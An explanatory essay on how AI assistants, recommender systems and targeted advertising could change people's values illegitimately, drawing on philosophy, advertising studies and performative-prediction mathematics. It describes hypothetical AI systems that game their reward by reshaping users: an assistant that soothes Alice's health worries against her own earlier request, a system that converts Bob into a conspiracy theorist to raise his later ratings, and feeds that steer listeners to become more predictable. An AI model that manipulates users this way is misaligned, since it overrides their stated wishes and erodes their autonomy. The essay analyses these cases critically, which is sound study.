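# How AI systems could change people's values illegitimately: mechanisms and evidence from advertising, media feeds and assistants

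## What value change is and when it is illegitimate

Illegitimate value change is a change in what a person cares about, through a process the person did not direct and could not readily slow, stop or redirect. Philosophers and computer scientists study the idea because software now picks much of what people read, watch and buy, and many people ask it for advice. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the content a user sees, such as the videos in a feed. An assistant is a conversational AI system, built on a language model, that answers questions, gives advice, drafts text or acts for a user. Developers train some systems of both kinds with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward over time. The reward might be a click, an hour of watching or a favourable rating.

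*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary user, Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. But its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it has learned that soothing her worries about her health achieves this better than urging her to eat well. It therefore soothes her worries, and Alice keeps her old eating habits without the guilt. By the end she is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the original request might well be horrified.

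Something in Alice has changed, although her diet is the same as before, so anyone who measured only her behaviour would miss it. The change could be any of several things.

### Values, preferences, attitudes and beliefs

A belief is a view about how the world is. Alice may have stopped believing that fast food endangers her, and evidence bears directly on whether she is right. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a person, policy or object, such as Alice's opinion of one burger chain. Researchers usually measure attitudes by survey. A preference is a ranking of options, which researchers usually infer from choices. A value is a guiding concern that shapes a person's judgements across many situations. If Alice values her health, that concern influences what she orders for lunch, whether she takes a job with night shifts and how late she stays at a party.

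Knowing what someone prefers tells us little about why they prefer it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because, mathematically, it only orders two options. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values. A person evaluates the options under each value separately, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. A preference can therefore change while the person's values stay the same, because the person has learned a new fact or weighed those values differently that day.

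Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use "preference" more broadly, for any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about liking or disliking. They too distinguish preferences from beliefs, since a belief describes the world and a preference concerns how the world ought to be. They also explain why behaviour is weak evidence of preference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that nobody can work out from a person's conduct both what the person prefers and how rational the person is without adding assumptions about what counts as reasonable. Someone who watches videos until three in the morning may love the videos, or may prefer to sleep but fail to act on that preference. People also often come to like what they have got used to doing, so a change in behaviour may lead to a change in preference later without showing that one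 has already happened.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports ratings of immorality and of punishment at three points in time, under a condition meant to make judgements stricter, one meant to make them more lenient, and a control condition. It concludes that AI systems can change "core moral values". That may have happened here, but a person may also rate an act as less immoral because they now believe it does less harm, because they have taken a kinder view of whoever did it, or because they care less about the thing the act violates. Only the last is a change in values, but all three could produce the same rating. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to look for the same shift in situations that the chatbot never raised.

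### Whether values change at all

Nora Ammann (2023) argued in *Premise one* that values are malleable, meaning that a person's values change over their life and could have changed differently. A child who hates all violence may grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who wants a strong state to keep the peace, and the early feeling doesn't determine which. Her main argument starts from the limits of human minds. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations they have no view on, and forming a view sometimes means acquiring a new value or refining an old one. For example, someone who once took honesty to mean saying nothing false may come to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

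Ammann takes further cases from two philosophers. L. A. Paul writes about transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent or living in an unfamiliar culture, which change what people care about in ways they could not fully have imagined beforehand. Agnes Callard writes about aspiration, in which people work towards a value they only half grasp, such as by persisting with difficult food or music on a hunch that it will be worth the effort. Ammann reads Paul as treating transformative experiences as a kind of glitch in rational agency that people have to accept, and Callard as treating aspiration as a rational way of coming to value something.

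One objection is that only shallow values change. A man who wants a yellow box because it holds chocolates will lose interest once it is empty, but we wouldn't say his values had changed. Similarly, a person who learns to love poetry may just have found a new source of pleasure, which they valued all along. Ammann replies that one can posit a deeper fixed value behind any change, so doing so explains nothing. One reader of her essays still disagreed, arguing that people's ultimate values are precisely those they would not want to lose. But the same reader granted that actual people are too incoherent to have fixed ultimate values and cannot reliably tell which of their values are ultimate, so the practical problem remains much the same.

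### A test of process

Ammann's 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, condenses a longer argument that includes the premise from the essay on malleability, that values are malleable. The other premises are that some changes of value are legitimate and others are illegitimate, and that AI systems have a growing capacity to affect how people's values change. She concludes that AI developers must make sure that their systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

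Most of the difficulty lies in the claim about legitimacy, because the usual way of judging a choice assumes that the person's values stay the same. In an example from *Choosing for changing selves I*, whether to carry an umbrella depends on the chance of rain and on how much the walker values staying dry. But if a decision will change what the person values, the best choice under the old values may not be the best under the new ones, and it is unclear which values should have authority.

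Ammann avoids this problem by judging the process of change rather than the resulting value. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes an institution's procedures. She judges a process by how far the person determined it and how far they remained able to correct its course by slowing, halting or redirecting it. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some cases may fall between legitimate and illegitimate.

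She tries the test on three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that his friend hears something in it that he doesn't. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, free to give up at any time, and gradually comes to love the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Even if she chose freely to attend her first meetings, she could not control what the cult then did to her or easily escape it. Daniel and Elsa end up with the same value, so the value itself cannot be what makes Elsa's case objectionable.

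Finley's case is harder to judge. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system suggests a series of videos about its joys, and a few weeks later Finley is buying books and going to concerts. Unlike Daniel, Finley had no prior hunch to follow. The company that runs the system tunes it largely for its own revenue, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to step back and reconsider. (Ammann argues elsewhere that the deeper danger is a system whose predictions change the people it makes predictions about.) Still, nobody drugged Finley or physically forced Finley to watch. Ammann declines to call the case legitimate or illegitimate, and says it has elements of both.

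That seems right, and it also shows that a process can pass one part of her test and fail the other. Finley could have closed the app at any moment and so, in one sense, had full power to halt the process. But people use that power only after noticing that a process is under way, and a few weeks of enjoyable videos give them little reason to notice.

### Rival tests

A person's later approval is a poor test of whether a change to their values was legitimate. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a refined version of this test for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice that leave every option open. As *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) restates it, a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think and freedom from bias. The test works fairly well when a cafeteria lists the salads first,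 but it fails when the nudge changes what the person values. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a contentedly child-free person into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though the government steered them towards a goal they did not have, knowing that the nudge would give them that goal.

More reflection doesn't help, because the gladness involves no mistake in reasoning. It follows from values that the influence put there. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a toy model in which a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the system's conspiracy content at minus 100 before the change and plus 100 after it. A designer who counts only the later score gives the system an incentive to convert Bob at the first opportunity. Carroll and colleagues call this standard a "carte blanche" for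 influence.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that for life-changing decisions the test may not determine which option is better, since people might be happy with whichever they chose. One possible fix is to ask for the person's assent both before and after the decision. Pettigrew considers this, finds a problem with it too, and turns to a method that combines the utilities of a person's earlier and later selves.

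Researchers who study real conversations face the same problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude, sets rules for distinguishing distorted values from legitimate development. It counts a case as distortion only if the user voices regret or discomfort and connects it to the AI's influence, for example by saying the AI talked them into a moral position. A user who credits a therapist with the change doesn't count. The rule sensibly keeps the researchers from blaming the assistant for changes that began elsewhere, but it includes only people who have come to reject the change, so it would miss Alice, who has no regrets.

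Franklin and colleagues look instead to people's wishes about their own preferences. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. A jealous man may wish to be less jealous and still object to a partner who secretly conditions the jealousy out of him. Respecting both kinds of wish would protect him better than asking whether he is pleased with the result. But these wishes can change too. An influence strong enough to alter what a person wants may also alter what they want to want, so someone has to decide which point in time to take their wishes from. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak wish about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

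Another approach, used by Carroll and colleagues, says that a system influences someone if their preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This comparison helps establish whether a system had any effect, but it is little help in judging whether the effect was legitimate. A good tutor or a therapy chatbot also changes people, and people use them for that reason. The way someone would have developed without the system is also not always good.

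Alice's case divides these tests:

- By endorsement afterwards, the assistant did well, because she is content and approves of how things went.
- By the wishes she held at the outset, it did badly. She had asked for help against exactly this slide.
- The comparison with no assistant yields no verdict until someone establishes what she would have done alone. If her resolve would have collapsed within a month and taken the guilt with it, the assistant changed little; if she would have gone on worrying until she dieted, it changed a great deal.
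- By Ammann's test the change looks illegitimate either way. Alice did not set out to stop worrying, and unless she knew what the assistant was doing she had no chance to stop it.

Ammann's verdict seems the most persuasive of the four, partly because, as Carroll and colleagues note, one can keep the mathematics of Bob's case the same and change the story until the influence looks desirable. If so, knowing what a person preferred before and after is not enough to settle whether a change was legitimate, and one also has to know how it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral preferences shift between feedback sessions. It argues that developers should follow the legitimate shifts and might ignore the illegitimate ones, which requires knowing the reasons for each shift.

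### Objections to the process test

Suppose Alice's assistant had done what she first asked and refused every burger, and after a year she had come to care about her health for its own sake. She would have directed that process as clearly as anyone could, but she could not have halted it, because an assistant that gave way whenever she changed her mind would have been useless to her.

A reader raised a similar objection with Ammann, using the example of a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. The reader suggested that some changes might be acceptable even though the person cannot correct their course, provided that the person approves now and a wiser, better-informed future version of them would approve too. Ammann found the example appealing, but replied that a person might have several possible wiser versions who disagree, and that in practice nobody knows what such a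 version would accept. She also admitted that her test has limited aims and would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out. She would rather lose some good changes than drop the requirement and risk much worse ones.

Her answer is reasonable for a button that someone else presses, but less convincing for the standing order, which Alice herself gave. A more charitable reading of the test would let Alice bind herself for a period, as long as she can cancel with some notice.

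Upbringing and education are a more serious difficulty, because parents and teachers shape children's values long before the children can direct the process. Applied strictly, the test would make most of this influence illegitimate. Ammann wants to check her account against both cases, and she offers self-determination as a starting point, not a complete theory. The same problem arises in a milder form for adults. Another reader observed that people take on the values of nearly every social group they join and rarely see this as bad. A third worried that powerful people have long shaped others' values for their own ends, and gave jingoism as the clearest example. Ammann agreed, and said that nobody escapes their ideological surroundings and that people can at most look for processes that sometimes push beyond them. On this view, the useful question about an AI system is whether it leaves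 people more or less able to revise the values they have absorbed.

That question also covers the harm of blocking legitimate value change. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the series that includes Ammann's essays, treats this as a separate risk. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences when he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot keeps serving those early preferences, it may encourage the patterns just when he would have begun to doubt them.

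### Manipulation and power

Elsa's cult manipulates her, but illegitimate value change and manipulation may not be the same thing. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how the person decides. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), they ask how manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion. They grant that it can cost people money, but argue that its deeper harm is to autonomy. Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and one proposal treats it as influence by someone who is careless about how the influence works on the other person.

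On either definition, manipulation and value change overlap, but each can occur without the other. A website that tricks a shopper into one overpriced purchase manipulates the shopper without changing their values. Finley's values may have changed even though the platform never hid that it recommends videos.

Both ideas also apply to one person at a time. Benn and Lazar (2022), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think that this misses the larger problem. They consider three complaints against using AI to analyse people's data and target interventions that shape their behaviour, namely that it invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them. Each complaint can be about what a system does to an individual. It can also be about how the whole practice affects the distribution of power, knowledge and resources, and about effects that are small for each person but large in total.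 Benn and Lazar find the complaints stronger in this structural form, and they conclude that the real problem is a crisis of legitimacy, in the political sense of whether those who hold power are entitled to it. Suppose a feed made ten million listeners slightly fonder of whatever is cheapest to license. Each of them could easily leave, so applying Ammann's test to each listener might reveal nothing worse than Finley's case, but one could still ask what entitles a company to change the tastes of ten million people.

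*Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also challenges the individual complaint. It argues against what it calls the control argument, which holds that automated influence harms users because they have little or no control over it. It draws on evidence about how well targeted advertising works and how people control their attention. If users keep more control than critics suppose, fewer of them have undergone illegitimate change by Ammann's standard. How many have depends partly on how strongly advertisements and feeds influence people.

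## Advertising and the dispute over manufactured wants, 1958 to the 2010s

Economists argued about whether companies manufacture people's wants long before software chose which advertisements people saw. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the usual argument that ever more goods should be produced because people want them. He imagined a man in whom demons stir a passion each morning for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the demons came on their own, we should applaud whoever made the goods he craved. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and trying to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons than with more goods.

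Galbraith thought that in rich societies, the process of satisfying wants increasingly creates them too. He called this the "dependence effect". It works passively when one person's new car makes a neighbour want one, and actively when producers advertise. If production creates the wants it satisfies, he argued, nobody can assume that more production leaves people better off, because they may just have more wants and more goods to meet them. He added that advertisers can persuade only people who are far from physical need, since hungry people already know they want food.

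Friedrich Hayek replied in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961) that a want isn't unimportant just because it is learned. He agreed that people learn most of their wants from others, and thought the innate ones probably stop at food, shelter and sex. But nobody felt a need for novels before novels existed, and schools deliberately try to give children a taste for literature. He argued that if learned wants were unimportant, nearly all of human culture would be too.

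Hayek also accused Galbraith of sliding from the claim that producers influence wants to the claim that they determine them. He argued that every producer tries to shape people's tastes but competes with all the others and with the example of the consumer's neighbours, so none can decide what a particular person will want. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could do that.

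Hayek's logic seems right. Ammann's two jazz lovers acquired the same taste, one by patient listening and the other in a cult, so the fact that a taste was learned settles little by itself. But Hayek's concession leaves open the empirical question of how much power one firm could gain over what one person wants.

### Arrington and Crisp on autonomy

In the 1980s two philosophers argued about whether advertising violates autonomy, roughly a person's ability to make their own decisions. Much of the argument was about puffery, the use of exaggerated or suggestive claims to link a product with something people already long for. For example, an advertisement for a cosmetics colour called Pongo Peach promised an "adventure in paradise".

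In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Robert Arrington considered four ways advertising might violate autonomy and concluded that it seldom does any of them. Roger Crisp considered the same four in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987) and concluded that advertising violates autonomy in every one of these ways.

| | Arrington: autonomy fails when | Crisp's objection |
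|---|---|---|
| Autonomous desire | the buyer disowns the desire, as a kleptomaniac may disown the urge to steal | most people want not to be secretly manipulated, so they would disown the desire if they knew how it arose |
| Rational desire | the buyer lacks information relevant to what they already want | a desire is not rational if someone induced it by a technique the buyer could not accept |
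| Free choice | the buyer sees a good reason to refrain and buys anyway | by Arrington's standard, someone with electrodes in their brain acts freely as long as they can think up a justification |
| Control | the advertiser intends to bring about every condition the purchase requires | one person controls another by making them act for reasons they could not accept as good |

Arrington and Crisp disagreed about what repeat purchases show. Arrington often bought an advertised product again without regret, and he took this as evidence of autonomy. Crisp answered that repeat purchases might only show how well the advertising had worked. His main example was a New Jersey cinema where ice-cream sales reportedly rose after it flashed advertisements too briefly for the audience to notice. The story is doubtful, since James Vicary, the market researcher who publicised a similar New Jersey test in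 1957, later admitted that he had too little data for the result to mean anything. But Crisp's argument doesn't depend on the story being true. He thought that customers who learned of the trick would probably still crave ice cream, but would no longer accept the craving as their own.

Crisp's argument is weaker on people who don't mind being manipulated. He suggested that they ought to mind, and that their indifference might be evidence of profound manipulation. This makes his view very hard to refute, because both resentment of manipulation and indifference to it can be taken as support.

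Crisp would call all persuasive advertising illegitimate. He counted subliminal messages, puffery and repetition as persuasive, but not an ordinary notice of a clothes sale. Arrington would condemn only advertising that leads people to act on desires they disown or makes them buy compulsively, such as a technique that drove everyone to buy private jets and starve. In a note he also agreed that advertisers control people to the extent that they deliberately mould basic desires, but he saw little evidence that they do. He thought advertisers offer a particular car or hair dye to people who already want power or youth.

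Crisp's examples also rely on desires people already have, for power, sex or adventure. His complaint is therefore mostly about manipulation, which can leave a person's values unchanged. John Waide's essay *The Making of Self and World in Advertising* came closer to addressing value change. Waide found Arrington persuasive on autonomy but objected to advertisements that link products with friendship or esteem, because of the virtues and vices involved.

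### What advertising changes in children

Most of the research on whether advertising changes values concerns materialism in children, which researchers define as a preoccupation with possessions and a belief that products bring happiness and success. *Children's advertising exposure, advertised product desire, and materialism* (Opree, Buijzen and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 466 Dutch children aged 8 to 11 twice, a year apart. Exposure to television advertising predicted greater materialism over time, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09, meaning that a child whose exposure was one standard deviation higher would score about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on materialism. The children's desire for the advertised products accounted statistically for the whole effect. This suggests a route from preferences to values, in which a child first wants particular toys and then comes to care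 more about owning things.

The link between advertising exposure and materialism was somewhat stronger in Bulgaria, where commercial advertising arrived only after 1989. Opree, Petrova and Rozendaal (2019), in *Investigating the unintended effects of television advertising among children in former-Soviet Bulgaria*, surveyed 273 children in Sofia and found a coefficient of 0.14. They compare this with earlier estimates of −0.07 to 0.11 from a 2003 review. If 0.14 were a simple correlation, exposure would account for about 2 per cent of the differences in materialism between children. Because they surveyed the children only once, they could not establish whether advertising made children materialistic or materialistic children watched more of it.

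The Bulgarian figure has two further problems. The researchers measured exposure by asking how often children watched six television channels, so the result mixes the influence of the advertisements with that of the programmes around them. The materialism scale also covers beliefs about what makes people happy or successful, and those beliefs could change without a child caring more about possessions for their own sake.

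Understanding advertising may not always protect children from its influence. In Sofia, children who better understood that advertisements try to persuade and sell were less materialistic if they watched little, but more materialistic if they watched a lot. A University of Amsterdam summary (2012) describes an earlier analysis of 466 Dutch children, in which low life satisfaction was associated with materialism among those who saw a lot of advertising. Perhaps advertisements offer unhappy children a remedy, which would fit Arrington's view that advertisers appeal to needs people already have.

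Experiments give better evidence of causation, but they mostly measure which product a child picks. In *Children's Television Advertising and Brand Choice* (1977), researchers randomly assigned six- to eight-year-olds to watch a television show with either a commercial for an unknown brand or a control advertisement. The commercial significantly changed which brand they chose. In *The 30-second effect*, preschoolers picked advertised foods more often after watching a videotape with commercials than after watching the same tape without them.

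Even these effects are not reliable. *Effects of Advertising on Food Consumption Preferences in Children* (2020) found a clear influence on four- to six-year-olds only for well-known, long-established products. Among children who had seen a commercial for one sugary cereal, 54.9 per cent chose it, compared with 55.6 per cent of those who had not. *Food marketing, eating and health outcomes in children and adults*, a 2025 review, describes two experiments on older children's food preferences. Television advertising made the test foods taste better to the children in one experiment and made no difference in the other.

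People's choices can change without a change in their attitudes, let alone their values. *An experimental study on the impact of television advertising on children* found that advertising changed what children did but found no systematic change in their attitudes, though the researchers wondered whether their measure of attitudes was at fault. *Children and Advertising* (1999), a sceptical review, adds that youth fads often come before the advertising blamed for them.

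The evidence that advertising changes children's choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes their values. An effect of 0.09 over one year could still matter if it built up through childhood, but it could also fade, and we can't tell which from two surveys a year apart.

### Auctions, selection and persuasion

Television advertisers bought whole audiences, whereas an online platform can hold an auction each time someone loads a page, with an outcome that depends largely on machine learning. In the basic version, each advertiser bids what it will pay for a click, and a model trained on past clicks predicts how likely this person is to click on each advertisement. The platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click rate to estimate the revenue from showing that advertisement once, then shows the advertisement with the highest estimate. Google began ranking search advertisements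 in roughly this way in 2002, and later systems include other factors, such as estimates of quality.

Suppose a running-shoe shop bids $2 per click and a piano school bids $5. The model predicts that a keen runner has a 3 per cent chance of clicking on the shoe ad and a 0.5 per cent chance of clicking on the piano ad. The shop scores 6 cents and the school 2.5 cents, so the runner sees the shoe ad, although the shop bid less than half as much. For someone who never runs, the predicted chance of a click is 0.5 per cent for both ads. The shop then scores 1 cent and the school still scores 2.5 cents, so this person sees the piano ad.

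The auction has selected people already inclined to buy shoes. Anyone reading the sales figures can easily mistake this selection for persuasion, in which the advertisement makes someone buy who otherwise wouldn't have. Suppose that, without any advertisement, 5 per cent of 10,000 runners would buy from the shop this week, as would 0.5 per cent of 10,000 other people. The advertisement raises a runner's chance of buying to 5.5 per cent.

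- The 10,000 runners all see the advertisement, and 550 of them buy.
- The 10,000 others see the piano school's advertisement instead, and 50 of them buy shoes.
- Comparing the groups, the shop might credit its advertisement with 500 extra sales.
- Without it, 500 runners would have bought anyway, so it really produced 50.

Selection has made the advertisement look ten times as influential as it was. To find the true figure, the shop would have to withhold the advertisement from a random half of the runners and compare the two halves. Even the 50 extra buyers may only have switched from another shoe shop, without coming to care more about running.

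Field experiments suggest that this happens with real advertisers. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published experiments in 2015 in which eBay stopped buying some of its search advertisements. When it stopped advertising on searches for its own name, nearly all the lost clicks came back through the ordinary search results. Its other search advertisements influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers, who would have bought anyway. But an experiment on 1.6 million customers of a large retailer, which Randall Lewis and David Reiley published in 2014, found that online advertisements raised purchases by about 5 per cent.

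Selection can be harmful, since the same auction could match a casino's ad with a compulsive gambler without changing anything about the gambler. But a platform that predicts clicks very well may have much less power over people's wants than its sales figures suggest.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Psychological targeting tries to persuade people by fitting advertisements to their personalities. It became notorious through the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the firm's chief executive promoted its "ostensible success" at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities. In the best-known scientific test, Sandra Matz and three co-authors ran three Facebook campaigns in 2017 that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers guessed how extraverted or open to experience people were from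 the pages they had liked, then showed them advertisements that did or did not match. Matched advertisements produced up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases.

These are relative figures, and the purchases were rare. The largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases, about one for every 8,000 women. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* points out that Matz and her co-authors did not claim that every individual can be targeted successfully.

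Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Matz and her co-authors had not fully randomised who saw which advertisement. The researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook's software decided which members of each audience saw each version, favouring people likely to respond. If the outgoing version attracted a few early clicks from extraverts who loved make-up, the software might then have shown it to more people like them, and the matched advertisement would have done better because it reached readier buyers. The researchers replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results.

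They may be right, since the software would have had to favour the matched version in all three campaigns, which were for different products. But the design can't rule that out. *Independently testing prosocial interventions* (2025) warns that researchers who use platforms' advertising tools may not be able to assume random assignment. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* (2026) reports that Meta's system did not seem to distribute the test advertisements at random.

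Language models have removed one practical obstacle, the cost of writing a separate message for each type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported studies with 1,788 participants in total and found that personalised messages written by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones. In a larger 2024 experiment on political issues, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that a model's messages persuaded people, but those tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than its best general message. So personalisation may matter less than the quality of the writing, at least in politics.

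Work from 2025 and 2026 on AI-written advertisements outside chatbots has not settled the matter, but a study of defences is more informative. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) used real political advertisements from Facebook, which a language model had scored for their fit with a personality type. In three studies, pop-up warnings did not remove the persuasive advantage of advertisements matched to the viewer's personality. Crisp had made a similar prediction about his cinema audience, that they would still want the ice cream after learning why they wanted it. His other prediction, that they would then disown the want, is the one that bears on legitimacy, and tests of an advertisement's persuasiveness don't measure whether people disown the wants it produces.

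## Recommender systems that shape what they predict, 2020 to 2023

The model behind an advertising auction predicts who will click, and the auction works whether or not people's wants change. A recommender system makes similar predictions, but showing people what it predicts they will like can also affect what they like. If a system predicts that a listener will enjoy jazz and fills her feed with it, she may come to enjoy jazz partly because the system predicted she would.

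Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before recommender systems existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so undermines itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can still come true after it is published. For example, suppose a forecast of 0 per cent turnout would lead to 30 per cent turnout, a forecast of 100 per cent would lead to 80 per cent, and turnout varies without jumps as the forecast changes. Then at least one forecast in between would match the turnout it leads to.

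### Fitting people or steering them

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this idea into machine learning. They call a prediction performative when it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default will charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The standard theory of machine learning ignores such effects and assumes that people behave the same way whichever model a firm uses. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption and judge a model by its performative risk:

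$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts. $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that people produce once the firm uses that model, and $Z$ is one example from it, such as a listener's details and her next choice of song. The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. Performative risk is therefore a model's average error on people already exposed to its predictions. Because $\theta$ appears twice, a firm can lower the error either by fitting the model to people better or by changing people.

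Suppose a listener picks jazz half the time and folk the other half, at random. A system that guesses her next pick will be wrong half the time, whatever it guesses. If the firm then fills her feed with jazz until she picks it nine times in ten, the system can always guess jazz and be wrong only one time in ten. Its predictions improve because her listening has narrowed, not because it has learned anything new about her.

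Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, distinguish two strategies. In ex-ante optimisation, a firm chooses the model that does best on data it already has. In ex-post optimisation, it chooses the model that will do best on the data people produce after the model is in use. They split performative risk to match:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=R(\phi,\theta)+\big[R(\theta,\theta)-R(\phi,\theta)\big]$$

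The first term, $R(\phi,\theta)$, is the error that the new model $\theta$ makes on people as they behaved under an older model $\phi$. A firm lowers the first term by learning and the bracket by steering. For the jazz listener, the first term is 0.5 and the bracket is −0.4, so the total error is 0.1, and all of the improvement came from steering.

A system can reduce its prediction error by steering people, even when they respond only slightly to its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same reasoning applies to music. Suppose jazz fans pick jazz 70 per cent of the time if left alone, and that figure rises by a fifth of a percentage point for each point the system's prediction is above 50 per cent. The table compares three ways of choosing the prediction. The error is the squared gap between the prediction and what happens, counting a jazz pick as 1 and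 anything else as 0.

| How the firm chooses its prediction | Predicted chance of jazz | Actual chance of jazz | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the data from before the system | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrain on new data until the prediction settles | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Minimise performative risk | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A firm that keeps retraining its model ends up with a prediction that is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. But the firm can get an even lower error by exaggerating how much fans like jazz. This makes the prediction slightly wrong, but it also makes the fans' choices more one-sided and so easier to predict.

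The gap between the last two rows is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that a stable model's performative risk can be far above the minimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data collected while it is in use give the firm no reason to doubt it.

Accuracy is therefore no evidence that a system has left people unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, however much the predictions influence the data. It then examines whether such predictors are valuable.

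This mathematics doesn't explain how a prediction could change a taste, but Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* points to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. If a system predicts that someone will like a kind of song, it shows them more of it, and they come to like it at least a little more. This explains how a preference could change, but not whether the person's values change too.

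### Measuring the power to steer

How far a firm can profit from steering depends on how much people respond to it. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in a population by changing its algorithm:

$$P=\sup_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,z_i^{a})\big]$$

- $n$ is the number of people in question, and $i$ picks out one of them.
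- $A$ is the set of changes the firm could make to its algorithm, and $a$ is one of them.
- $z_i$ is whatever the investigator measures about person $i$ now, and $z_i^{a}$ is what that measurement would be if the firm made change $a$.
- $d$ is the distance between those two measurements, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance.
- $\sup$ picks out the change with the largest effect (strictly, the least upper bound on the effects).

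Suppose a music service has 1,000 subscribers, and let $z_i$ be the share of subscriber $i$'s plays that are jazz. One change to the algorithm would move 500 subscribers from 50 to 90 per cent jazz and not affect the rest. The average change in $z_i$ would be 0.2, so the firm's performative power is at least 0.2. It could be higher, because an untested change to the algorithm might shift listening further.

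The choice of $z$ determines what kind of power the investigator measures. For viewers of a video platform, Hardt and colleagues suggest using the time each person spends watching a certain genre, such as radical content. In principle, an investigator could instead use answers to a questionnaire about values. Hardt and colleagues warn that power isn't the same as harm. The formula counts change in any direction, so a service that got people to listen to more varied music would score as highly as one that narrowed their taste by the same distance.

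They prove that a firm's performative power, $P$, limits what it can gain by steering. The loss of the model that best fits old data exceeds the loss of the best steering model by at most $4LP$, where $L$ reflects how sharply the loss responds to changes in the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering and can lower its loss only by learning.

In Hardt and colleagues' simple market model, the ability to personalise decisions increases a firm's power and competition reduces it. If users always go to whichever firm serves them better, two firms offering the same service are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero. This resembles Hayek's reply to Galbraith that no producer can determine people's wants while competing with others. But real feeds are not interchangeable, because a user who leaves one may lose years of viewing history and connections to friends.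 Hardt and colleagues add that firms acting together could regain the power of a monopoly.

They took their first real estimate from an earlier study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. An advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per showing in the first slot than in the second, an increase of 21 per cent over the second slot's average rate. This is a lower bound on the search engine's power over clicks, because the search engine can do more than swap two advertisements.

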